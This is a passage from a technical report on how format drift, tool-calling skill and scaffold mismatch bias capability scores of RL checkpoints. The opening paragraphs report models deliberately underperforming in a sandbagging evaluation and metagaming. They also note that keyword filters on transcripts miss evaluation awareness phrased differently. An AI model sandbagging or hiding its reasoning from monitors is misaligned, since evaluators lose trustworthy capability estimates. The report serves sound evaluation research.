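None of these changes would break a scaffold's parser, which ignores the content of the reasoning, but they can affect a capability score. In Sandbagging QA, exp-rl-cap-late deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples and the released o3 in 10.8%, so the score lost to deliberate underperformance can differ between a checkpoint and the finished model. The changes also weaken automated review. A filter that searches transcripts for "test" or "evaluation" might work well on an early checkpoint but would miss a late one that writes "scoreboard".

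The effect of later training on metagaming varied by environment. Between exp-rl-cap-late and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in Log Falsification, barely changed in Impossible Coding Task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in Sandbagging QA. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way in Log Falsification or only stopped writing it down.

### Answer thrashing

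A checkpoint can also produce a correctly formatted answer that contradicts its own reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a case from training in which the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote 48 each time it tried to state the result. It noticed the error and still submitted 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

In many of these cases, the reward label was wrong. Training had given higher reward for 48, so the model had memorized that answer even though its reasoning still led to 24. Anthropic's analysis of the activations supported this account, because an internal feature that promotes "48" was already active while the model read the question.

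The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revises the explanation. Anthropic found thrashing in that model on other sequences too, such as variable names in code, and now thinks memorizing any sequence can cause it, whether or not a label is wrong. The model usually recovers and gives the right output. Occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts for Mythos Preview, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 0.03%. It does not expect to see much of the behaviour in ordinary use. If memorization is the cause, thrashing should also be rare in capability tests, provided the test problems were not in the training data. When it does happen, the output will still parse, since an empty list or a wrong variable name can be a valid argument,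 and the scorer will record an ordinary failure.

### What developers do about drift

Developers can make the format part of the reward, penalize formatting errors, or train on well-formatted examples, and each method affects the checkpoint differently.

The simplest format reward sets the score to zero for any attempt with a malformed turn. This keeps training from reinforcing the formatting error, but a correct solution with a bad tag then scores the same as a wrong solution.

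A penalty separates malformed attempts from honest failures. Suppose a group of eight has four passes, three honest failures and one malformed attempt. If the malformed attempt earns 0, its advantage is −0.5, the same as that of the honest failures. If it earns −1, as in Liu and colleagues' final runs, its advantage is −1.375 and that of the honest failures is −0.375, so training pushes against it almost four times as hard. Small penalties may act slowly. *EmbodyAgent* deducted 0.05 for each block of code that crashed, and the wave of errors still lasted more than ten rounds.

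Penalizing length can lower a model's performance. When Liu and colleagues penalized long inputs and extra turns, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, was 60.0% at update 250 but 20.3% at update 350. Averaged over ten matched checkpoints, the penalty lowered the score by 6.5 points. If the developers had tested only the checkpoint at update 250, they would have judged the recipe a success.

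Strict format rules in training also limit what a checkpoint practises. Liu and colleagues' scaffold rejects explanatory text between the reasoning and the tool call, and more than one call per turn, although Qwen's template allows both. In training, it ends the attempt after a malformed turn, whereas in evaluation it reports the error to the model and lets it continue. The resulting checkpoint should make few format errors in that scaffold, but RL has given it no practice in recovering from them. A production scaffold may well expect the explanatory text or parallel calls that the checkpoint learned to avoid.

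Supervised examples restore a format directly because they raise the probability of the right tokens whether or not the model's attempts succeed. Developers can use them before RL, as DeepSeek did for R1, or mix them into the RL updates. In one of the best runs in *Singularity-Bench*, all the training examples used the same prompt framing as the later RL stage and ended in the answer format that the grader required. The model also learns the examples' style and length, so a checkpoint trained on a heavy mixture may reason more like the examples and less in the way that worked during RL.

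SkyRL's coding example re-renders each turn through the chat template before training on it. This corrects flaws in the reasoning tags, so the model trains on the corrected version.

### How often drift breaks a parser

No public study appears to have counted, across the checkpoints of one RL run, how often format drift stops a tool call from running and how often it only makes the call look odd. The available figures measure other things. In *MiRL* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, 5.1% of the steps identified as errors had prose, an unfinished reasoning block or tool markup where the command should have been. This suggests that format was a small part of that agent's problems, but the figure is a share of its errors, not of all its turns.

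Liu and colleagues' 13 malformed turns suggest that such turns more often run than fail with current parsers, since a call still ran for 12 of them with vLLM's parser and 11 with SGLang's. But the researchers chose the flaws by hand, and nobody has reported how often RL produces each one. To apply their sorting scheme to real checkpoints, a developer could save the raw text of every turn, compare it with the chat template, and run it through the production scaffold's parser. The developer could then count the malformed turns that ran as written, ran after a repair, ran with a changed action, or did not run. The changed actions are worth counting separately because neither a successful call nor the parser's log would reveal them.

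## Tool-calling conventions the checkpoint has not learned

Some checkpoints have never learned to call the scaffold's tools, because that training comes later in the run or happens on another branch. This differs from format drift, which affects checkpoints that once called tools correctly.

### When a model learns to call tools

Developers often teach tool calling with supervised examples first, then with RL in an environment with working tools. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to use a Python interpreter this way. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, automatically replaced manual calculations with code and its output, and discarded examples with format errors or wrong final answers. After two passes over these examples, the model could mark off a block of code so that the software would run it. During RL, while the model was solving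 each problem, an interpreter ran its code. A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with no separate reward for the code.

The supervised step teaches a checkpoint to use the tools in the examples, but this skill may not carry over to other tools. According to *MATCH* (2026), a study of rewards for tool use, earlier work found that models trained this way generalize poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments. A checkpoint trained only with a Python interpreter may therefore struggle with a production scaffold's edit tool.

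Some developers skip the supervised step. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) started RL from Qwen2.5-Math base models with no post-training. This worked partly because the model already tended to write code. When the prompt asked it to combine reasoning with programs, about 40% of its answers contained code at the start of training. RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. *ToRL* sampled 16 attempts per problem, so if each has a 40% chance of containing code, at least one almost certainly will. If the chance is 0.1%, only about 1.6% of problems will have any attempt with code, and RL will have very little to reinforce.

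Long RL training without tools leaves a model in roughly that position. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm. One was trained without a tool, then tested with a limit of four code calls per problem. It averaged 0.14 calls and scored 22.7% over seven test sets. Another was trained and tested with a limit of 20 calls. It averaged 3.5 calls and scored 31.0%. The higher test limit probably explains little of the gap, since raising the limit from 4 to 20 in both training and testing added less than one point for a smaller model.

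An earlier training stage can change how often a checkpoint calls tools, even when the final stage is identical. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only on the accuracy of its answers to questions about images made about one tool call per question. Another model was first rewarded for using tools, then given the same accuracy training on the same data and prompts. It made three to five calls per question, although the accuracy stage did not reward tool use.

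RL can also move a model away from what it learned in the supervised step. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes training a model on a number puzzle with tool calls. One RL run strayed far from its supervised starting point after about 35 steps, so the developers used the checkpoint from step 30. An evaluator therefore needs to know a checkpoint's step number, which training stages came before it, and which tools those stages used.

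### Missing, malformed and badly timed calls

A checkpoint with poor tool use may make no calls, make them in the wrong syntax, or make valid calls at the wrong time.

When a model doesn't call its tools, the transcript contains only its own text. The model multiplies large numbers by hand or describes what a file probably contains before answering. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, never wrote code when prompted to use a Python tool. Its average over three mathematics tests fell from 36.4% without the tool to 31.0% with it. The whole drop came from the 2025 AIME (a US school mathematics contest), where it went from six correct answers out of 30 to none. The sample is small, but it suggests that merely offering a model an unfamiliar tool can lower its score.

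A better prompt can fix missing calls if the model already learned to make them in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to solve problems with code, used code in 95% of its answers when it had the tool, and its average score rose from 34.4% to 41.6%. If a checkpoint still makes no calls after the prompt names the tool, explains when to use it and gives an example, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help much.

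Malformed calls are easier to spot because the transcript contains something evidently meant as a call. It may have the wrong wrapper or argument name, and an error message often follows. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) shows how such errors can be graded. Its reward for tool training gives 1 point to an answer whose sections appear in the right order. A separate score, scaled from −3 to 3, compares the call with a reference call on the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values.

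Suppose the reference call asks for the weather with `location` set to San Francisco and `unit` set to Celsius, and the model writes `city` instead of `location`. The matching tool name earns 1 point. Of the three argument names that appear in either call, one is in both, which earns 1/3. One of the two values matches, which earns another point. The total is 2⅓ out of a possible 4, which scales to 0.5, and the format point brings the reward to 1.5 out of 4. A production scaffold would reject the call, but an evaluator could use the same scoring to tell whether a checkpoint's rejected calls were near misses or badly wrong.

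*MATCH* lists other rewards that score a whole call as right or wrong, and one, Tool-Zero, that scores the parts of a call and changes how strictly it does so during training. Early and late checkpoints from a run with a reward like Tool-Zero's have trained to different standards, so a change in their error rates may partly reflect the reward schedule.

Prompts can fix many malformed calls, because the model can copy the format from an example. The prompt that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Search-R1*, which trains models to use a search engine, explains the tags around a query in a few sentences. If the model still produces neither a search nor an answer, the software inserts a line, written as if by the model, saying that its action was incorrect and that it should rethink. The failed attempt counts towards the limit on actions. A correct description of the format is not always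 enough. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that some trained agents did much worse after the tool schema changed, even though the prompt described the new one.

Open-weight models can be used to measure the effect of malformed calls when a model certainly has the skill. Several companies may serve the same weights, each with its own chat template and parser, so if one provider's calls fail the schema check more often than another's on the same prompts, the cause lies in the serving software. The OpenRouter parser bug behind Kimi K2.6's malformed calls, described earlier, is one example, but a single route to a single model does not give a typical error rate. A developer could measure the error rate for a checkpoint by sending the same requests through its own server and the production scaffold's, then counting the calls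 that fit the schema in each.

Badly timed calls are the hardest to notice, because every call runs and returns a result. The model may search for a fact it has already stated, or write code to check an answer it has already given. Qian and colleagues show a model, trained on examples of long reasoning, that imitated phrases such as "but wait" and used an unsuitable tool when it should have declined to use it. A prompt can impose a fixed rule, such as running the tests before submitting, but it cannot easily help the model judge whether a particular call is worth making.

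Timing also depends on the call limit during training. *Agent RL Scaling Law* trained models with limits of 2, 4 or 8 calls per problem and tested each with limits from 1 to 16. At a test limit of 16, the model trained with a limit of 8 beat the one trained with a limit of 2 by more than ten points on AIME problems. At a test limit of 1, the models trained with higher limits could do slightly worse. A checkpoint that learned to finish in two calls may therefore gain little from a production scaffold that allows many more.

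### Learning curves from open training runs

Four open runs from 2025 logged tool use during RL. Each model had a single tool, far fewer than a production scaffold offers.

| Run | Starting model and tool | How often the model called the tool | Successful calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after supervised examples; Python | In nearly 98% of answers by the end (400 steps) | Correct pieces of code on the test set rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 | AIME 2024: 40.9% before RL, 67.0% after |
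| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base; Python | From 40% to 80% of answers in the first 100 steps | Share of code that ran rose throughout | AIME 2024: 43.3% after RL |
| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Qwen2.5-7B base; Python | Fell at first, then rose; 89% of answers in the final model | Correct answers containing code rose sharply along with reward | Average of three mathematics tests: 52.3% after RL |
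| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base; Wikipedia search | Rose mainly after step 100 | Valid searches per answer rose | Exact matches on seven question sets: 43.1% after RL |

These runs differ most in their first hundred steps. Li and colleagues' model doubled its use of code. Jin and colleagues' model learned to leave out filler, which shortened its answers, but its reward rose only slightly. Most of the gain came later, once it searched often. *Agent RL Scaling Law* reports that code use dipped first, and attributes this to early code that was poor and earned little reward. A checkpoint from step 50 could therefore use tools worse than the model the run started from, and testing it would reveal little about step 400.

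Feng and colleagues measured tool use on each saved checkpoint. Among correct answers, the last piece of code ran successfully almost every time throughout training, but among wrong answers, the success rate fell as training went on. This is probably because the improving model was solving the easier problems, so the remaining failures came from harder ones that needed harder code. An evaluator who read only the failed transcripts would conclude that tool use was getting worse, even though the model was producing about five times as much correct code.

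In the one run that rewarded valid calls directly, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run, and performance did not improve. They suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards overly simple code that was unlikely to fail but less useful. A checkpoint's share of valid calls can also rise because its calls have become simpler and less useful.

Their headline result also needs a correction. They report an average of 62.1% over five mathematics tests, 14.7 points above a finished Qwen model with the same tool, but the five scores in their table average 56.1%, which cuts the lead to 8.7 points.

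### What a joint rise in calls and score proves

Li and colleagues' run allows a rough estimate of how much an early rise in tool use could add to the score. On AIME 2024, their tool-using model ended about 14 points above a model that had RL without the tool. About 83% of the tool-using model's answers contained code, according to *Agent RL Scaling Law*. If the whole lead came from those answers, each was about 17 points more likely to be correct. The 40-point rise in code use over the first 100 steps would then add about 7 points, or two of the 30 problems. The true gain at step 100 was probably smaller, because early code failed more often. Any early gain well beyond 7 points must have come from something else, such as better reasoning or better code in the answers that already used it.

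Training reward is a worse guide than test score, because early gains can come from learning the answer format, as they did in *Singularity-Bench*. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded correct format directly when training models to search, giving 0.1 for a completely wrong answer in the correct format and 0 for one in the wrong format.

Even when calls and test scores rise together, more training may be causing both. Testing each checkpoint with and without the tool checks this directly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* for 21 checkpoints, 80 training steps apart, of two models that could crop and enlarge parts of an image. They define the tool gap as accuracy with the tool available minus accuracy without it. Any change in accuracy with the tool is then the change in accuracy without it plus the change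 in the gap.

Suppose an early checkpoint scores 50% without the tool and 40% with it, a later one scores 62% and 60%, and the share of valid calls rises from 70% to 99% in between. Of the 20-point gain in the score with the tool, 12 points come from better performance without the tool. The other 8 come from the gap between the two scores shrinking from −10 to −2, so the later checkpoint still does slightly worse with the tool than without it.

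Ma and colleagues found something similar over six benchmarks. Most of the improvement was in the model's ability without the tool. RL also reduced the harm from the tool, because the model made fewer bad calls and was less disrupted by having the tool's description in the prompt. But RL made limited progress in teaching the model to use the tool to solve problems it otherwise failed.

Their result may not extend to other tools. Cropping shows the model a closer view of an image it already has, whereas a Python interpreter does exact arithmetic, which language models do badly. Feng and colleagues' model reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 with an interpreter, while the same starting model reached 40.0% after more than twice as many steps of text-only RL. The tool probably accounts for much of that difference.

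Ma and colleagues also split the benefit of tool calls into three factors, which helps to tell missing calls from ineffective ones. The benefit is the share of questions the model fails without the tool, times the share of those on which it calls the tool, times the share of those calls that lead to a correct answer. Missing calls lower the second factor and malformed calls lower the third. If a checkpoint fails half of the questions without the tool, calls it on 20% of them and succeeds on 60% of those, the calls add 6 percentage points to its accuracy. Calling the tool on 80% of the failed questions would add 24 points. The first factor shrinks as the model improves, so a later checkpoint that fails only 30% of questions without the tool would gain about 14 points at the same 80% call rate.

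The comparison is harder for a coding agent, which usually has to open files to fix a bug. An evaluator could paste the relevant files into the prompt and ask for the corrected code in plain text. If a checkpoint writes the fix this way but fails the same task in the production scaffold, it has at least that part of the skill, and the scaffold's score is too low.

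## Scaffolds tuned to finished models

A checkpoint that has learned to call tools can still score low in a production scaffold because developers tuned the scaffold to another model. They revise its prompt and tools after watching a released model fail, and a company that owns both the model and the scaffold can also train the model inside the scaffold.

### How a model and a scaffold come to fit each other

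Suppose a released coding model often reports a bug as fixed without running the tests. The scaffold's developers can add an instruction to the system prompt to run them, then repeat the failed tasks to see whether it helps. After many rounds, the prompt is partly a list of corrections to one model's mistakes. OpenAI writes Codex's instructions for particular models, as Bolin explains. A checkpoint makes different mistakes, so some of the corrections are useless to it and its own worst mistakes go uncorrected.

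A scaffold's tools can also fit a model's habits well or badly. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in OpenHands, an open-source agent platform. Kimi often sent edit calls without the required content, and OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. OpenHands stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of Kimi's edit calls, and only one of the stopped runs scored above zero. On one task, Kimi finished designing its solution but then sent the same malformed edit four times, and the run ended before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. One of them, openJiuwen, has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi didn't make the mistake with them. Those tools weren't designed around Kimi, but a company that shipped Kimi with its own scaffold could read the transcripts and make the same change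 deliberately.

Developers can also fit the model to the scaffold by training it in that scaffold. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without changing or reading the scaffold's code, so it also works for closed-source scaffolds. The scaffold sends its requests to a proxy, as it would to a commercial model provider. The proxy translates each request, passes it to the model in training, and records the exact tokens the model produces and their probabilities. When the run ends, a separate program scores the result, and the RL software updates the model on the recorded tokens.

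Xu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in each of four coding scaffolds. Every run started from the same weights and made one pass over 293 software-repair tasks. They then tested each model on SWE-bench Verified in its training scaffold.

| Scaffold | Solved before RL | Solved after RL in that scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
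| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Before training, the same model solved about nine times as many issues in Qwen Code, the scaffold made for Qwen models, as in Codex. Testing it only in Codex would have suggested that it could barely fix bugs.

The same amount of training added 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 to 6.2 in the other scaffolds. If general bug-fixing skill improved by about as much in every run, at least 16 points of the Codex gain came from learning to work in that scaffold. Xu and colleagues attribute the low starting score to Codex's unfamiliar tool calls, context handling and way of submitting a patch, but they did not test these separately. Even after training, the model solved fewer issues in Codex than it had solved in Qwen Code before training. Codex isn't hard for every Qwen model, though, since the larger Qwen3.6-35B in Zhang and colleagues' comparison,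 described earlier, finished nearly all of its runs there normally.

### The ALFWorld study

Xu and colleagues trained and tested each model in the same scaffold. A checkpoint in a production scaffold has often been trained in a different one, and Kim and colleagues at the Korean university POSTECH measured how such a move affects performance. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as "Heat a mug and put on the coffee table". The model acts through 13 tools, such as Go, Take and Heat. The team trained on 3,553 tasks and tested on 274 others.

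They built three scaffolds that differ in how much they tell the model:

- The poorest gives each tool a one-line description, such as "Move to a receptacle", and returns the plain result of each action.
- The middle one also lists, after every step, the tools the model can validly use at that moment.
- The richest adds detailed tool descriptions, including what the model must do before it can use each tool, and a line stating which object it is carrying.

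Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in each scaffold, using two RL algorithms, GRPO and GiGPO. GRPO compares whole attempts, as in the coding-agent training described earlier. GiGPO also compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts, so a useful step in a failed attempt can still get credit. Each run lasted 500 updates, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action.

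The team also took the models trained in the poorest scaffold and tested them in the richer ones, which is roughly what happens when an evaluator puts a checkpoint from a bare training environment into a production scaffold. The success rates of the 7B model, in percent, were:

| Scaffold during the test | No RL | GRPO in the test scaffold | GRPO in the poorest scaffold | GiGPO in the test scaffold | GiGPO in the poorest scaffold |
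|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 7.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Middle | 16.1 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Richest | 29.0 | 77.9 | 55.4 | 86.9 | 82.2 |

With GRPO, the model scored 20.7 and 22.5 points lower when the middle or richest scaffold was added only at test time than when it was also used in training. With GiGPO, the gaps were much smaller, at 3.4 and 4.7 points. For the 3B model, they were 4.2 and 10.1 points with GRPO and 13.9 and 14.5 with GiGPO. Adding the scaffold only at test time was worse in all eight comparisons, but the gap varied too much to predict its size for a new model.

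The untrained 7B model gained almost 22 points from the richest scaffold, while the one trained with GRPO in the poorest scaffold gained nothing. Results on tasks that ask the model to examine an object under a lamp suggest why. The untrained model solved 18.3% of them in the poorest scaffold. After GRPO in that scaffold, it solved none there and none in the richest, although the richest scaffold's tool description explains that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes the task. A model trained in the richest scaffold solved 86.0%. During RL in the poorest scaffold, the model seems to have learned a routine that left out the lamp, and it then did not follow instructions that would have corrected it.

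However, extra information did little harm. In the eight comparisons, a model trained in the scaffold that gave the least information never scored more than 1.4 points lower in one that gave more.

#### Changing the tools

Changing the tools did far more damage. Kim and colleagues kept the chores and scaffolds the same but merged the 13 tools into five, four of which take an `action` argument. To walk to a drawer, the model now had to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` instead of `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. They also tried a milder change that only renamed the tools and arguments. In both cases, the prompt described the new tools. These are the results for the 7B model trained with GiGPO:

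| Scaffold in training and test | Success with original tools | Success with renamed tools | Success with merged tools | Malformed calls with merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% | 81.2% |
| Middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% | 75.1% |
| Richest | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 4.3% |

The models from the two poorer scaffolds invented calls such as `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, which exist in neither version. The model from the richest scaffold made valid calls 95.7% of the time, but about a third of those calls could not be carried out at that point, such as taking an object from a closed drawer. Its success rate fell by 17 points, so a high share of valid calls does not prove that a checkpoint has adapted to a scaffold.

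Training with GRPO in the poorest scaffold produced the worst result. That model solved 55.6% of tasks with the original tools but only 2.7% with the merged ones, while the same model before RL solved 13.5% with the merged tools. RL can therefore leave a checkpoint worse in an unfamiliar scaffold than the model it started from, even as its score in the training scaffold rises steeply. Richer information in training did not always lead to better results with the merged tools. With GRPO, the model trained in the middle scaffold solved 63.6% of tasks with those tools, and the one trained in the richest scaffold solved 53.0%.

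#### Late adaptation and the limits of the study

Kim and colleagues then continued training 3B checkpoints from the poorest scaffold in a richer one for 100 updates, 20% of the original number. With GiGPO and the richest scaffold, success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained in that scaffold from the start. This closed a little over half of the gap, the best result of the four combinations they tried. With the middle scaffold, each algorithm closed only about a sixth of the gap.

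Both models are small, and nearly all the experiments used one simulated environment with short tasks. The middle and richest scaffolds get their list of valid tools from the simulator, and no production scaffold has such a list for a real codebase. Kim and colleagues repeated the tool-change test with the 3B model in WebShop, a simulated online store. When the tools changed, the model's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after GiGPO training in a less informative scaffold, but only from 65.3% to 61.9% after training in a more informative one. They did not repeat the late addition of a scaffold in WebShop.

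### A larger model in Claude Code

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a production scaffold. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 updates in one simple scaffold, on office-style tasks in a folder of files. On a related benchmark, it then scored 59.8 out of 100 in that scaffold, 48.1 on average in 18 variants it had not seen, and 46.0 in Claude Code. The drop in Claude Code is more realistic, because some of the variants were harsher than anything a company would ship. For example, they gave tools meaningless names and added tools that did nothing.

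PinchBench, another of their benchmarks, covers research, coding, scheduling and file tasks. RL in the single scaffold raised the model's average score in the unseen variants from 49.1 to 54.5, but its score in Claude Code fell from 51.5 to 50.3. An evaluator who tested the model only in Claude Code, before and after 300 updates, would have seen no progress. A run of the same length from the same starting model, alternating among 18 scaffolds, reached 59.8 in Claude Code.

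Training in one production scaffold did not prepare the model well for another either. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model scored 32.0 in Claude Code before RL, 35.4 after RL in the simple scaffold, and 36.3 after RL in OpenClaw, a full personal-assistant scaffold. For an evaluator, whether a checkpoint has trained in the scaffold used for the test matters more than whether it has trained in some production scaffold.

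### Scaffold effects in finished frontier models

Strong released models also depend on their scaffolds, in ways that are hard to predict. Li and colleagues tested 22 pairings of models and scaffolds on each of three sets of computer tasks. Their clearest result comes from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, of which they used 63:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor's own scaffold |
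|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% (Codex) |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands, but GPT leads by 30 in Pi, so which model ranks higher depends on the scaffold.

A vendor's own scaffold was not reliably the best for its model. Codex did not give GPT its highest score on any of the three benchmarks, trailing the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Each task ran only once, so small gaps may be chance, such as OpenHands' lead of five tasks out of 63 over Claude Code and Pi's lead of three over Codex. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks with Pi than with OpenHands, which is unlikely to be chance.

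In other comparisons, models do far better in their vendor's scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-5 solved 49.6% of tasks in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The GPT-5 figures come from public leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, so the entries may differ in more than the scaffold.

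The choice of scaffold hardly affects some models' scores. In *PolyWorkBench*, GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between 78.1% and 79.0% across the four scaffolds. This shows that a model can learn to work well in scaffolds from several developers, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a checkpoint without testing it.

### Are weaker models more sensitive?

An early checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, so it would help to know whether weaker models lose more in a badly chosen scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between average score and variation.

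One weak model, Qwen3.8-27B, accounts for part of this correlation. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, and 25.9 in another scaffold, Goose. Without it, the correlation is −0.67. For the other nine models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 5.0 to 9.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and was among the steadier models, but the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by about 9 points. There were only ten models, and the makers of the strongest ones built some of the scaffolds, so the pattern may reflect who made the models as much as the models' ability.

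Software repair results suggest that a weaker model can gain more from a complex scaffold than a stronger one. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries using OpenHands with those using the minimal mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. Hu and colleagues explain that issue repair involves fairly fixed steps and small edits, so a complex scaffold mostly makes up for what a weaker model cannot do alone.

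Their own experiments paired mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, and on open-ended work the pattern reversed. When the task was to write a whole program or work through a large repository, only the more capable models used the complex scaffold reliably. Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Structured file tools and subagents designed for the task helped most consistently, while context compression and general-purpose subagents sometimes lowered the score. Adding all the components raised the score by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of what a full production scaffold added.

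All of these weaker models are finished products whose developers had already trained them to call tools. A complex scaffold can only make up for missing skill if the model's calls reach the scaffold's tools, and an early checkpoint's calls may not. The 4B Qwen model in Codex is a better comparison for such a checkpoint than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands.

### Which way the bias runs for an early checkpoint

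A test for dangerous capabilities is meant to estimate the best score that someone could get from the checkpoint with reasonable effort. A score from one production scaffold can exceed this only by luck, because anyone testing the model could use the same scaffold. A checkpoint may well score higher in a production scaffold than in a minimal one, but the higher score isn't an overestimate, because the model can do the extra tasks with help that is freely available.

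Scores are therefore biased downwards, and the size of the bias depends mostly on how far the production scaffold's tools differ from those used in training. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding information around familiar tools lowered a trained model's score by at most 1.4 points, while merging the tools lowered it by up to 53. An evaluator could begin by comparing the tool names and arguments in the RL environment with those in the production scaffold. Even if they match, a model trained without the production scaffold's extra information may ignore it, as the 7B model ignored the description of the lamp.

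The bias can also change during training. If RL takes place in a different scaffold, each update may specialize the checkpoint further to that scaffold, so its production score may increasingly understate its skill. If RL takes place in the production scaffold, the gap between score and skill should shrink. Two checkpoints with the same production score may therefore differ in skill, and the trend in production scores may misrepresent the trend in skill.

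Testing in several scaffolds and reporting the highest score reduces the downward bias but introduces a small upward one. For example, if a checkpoint's true success rate is 50% in each of four scaffolds and the test has 63 tasks, the highest of the four scores will average about 56%, assuming chance errors are independent. Rerunning the test in the best scaffold and reporting only the new score removes the upward bias.

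### When a minimal scaffold is the fairer test

A minimal scaffold is fairer when the checkpoint has trained mainly with a command line, or when it has not trained with the production scaffold's tools and often misuses them. Bash commands appear throughout ordinary training text, but the argument names of a proprietary edit tool may not. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained Qwen model scored 34.2% in Pi, which has only four tools, and 34.6% in Qwen Code. A badly matched production scaffold lowered its score by 30 points.

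The production scaffold is the better choice for a checkpoint that was trained in it. It is also better for long tasks that depend on context management, provided the checkpoint has learned to use it.

A small scaffold can still cause failures. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs in Li and colleagues' tests ended with Pi waiting for a command that never finished. In one, Kimi K3 ran a script in the image editor GIMP without the line that closes the program. The call hung until the 40-minute deadline, and the run scored zero. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the shell there stopped the call after five minutes and returned a timeout message. Kimi then identified the mistake, found that the finished image already existed, checked it and passed.

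GPT-6 Astra suits Pi partly because it sets its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell calls in Pi. An early checkpoint may not have learned to do this. Pi also ends a run when a reply reaches the output limit, which could penalize a checkpoint that reasons at length. openJiuwen instead prompts the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs that resumed this way scored above zero.

A minimal scaffold is easy for a checkpoint to use because its prompt is short and its tools are familiar. An evaluator can add time limits, readable error messages and a way to continue after a truncated reply without making the scaffold harder to use, because none of these require the model to learn a new convention.

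## Adapting the scaffold or the checkpoint

If a checkpoint fits a scaffold poorly, an evaluator can change the scaffold, the checkpoint's weights, or both. Every change makes the test easier, so the evaluator needs to know whether the change removes an obstacle, as when a parser adds a missing bracket, or supplies part of the skill under test. If a prompt explains how to find a certain kind of bug, for example, the score overstates what the checkpoint can do alone.

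### Repairing calls and explaining errors

The smallest change is a parser that accepts slightly malformed calls. It can close an open tag, find a call inside an ordinary code block, or treat `filename` as `file_path`. Developers write these rules once, and they use almost no compute, but someone has to read a sample of each new checkpoint's malformed calls to check whether the rules still cover them. The repair adds no task knowledge if each malformed call has only one sensible reading. If a call gives the same argument twice, the parser has to choose between the values, and the wrong choice can delete a folder instead of listing it, as in Liu and colleagues' example. Returning an error is safer in that case.

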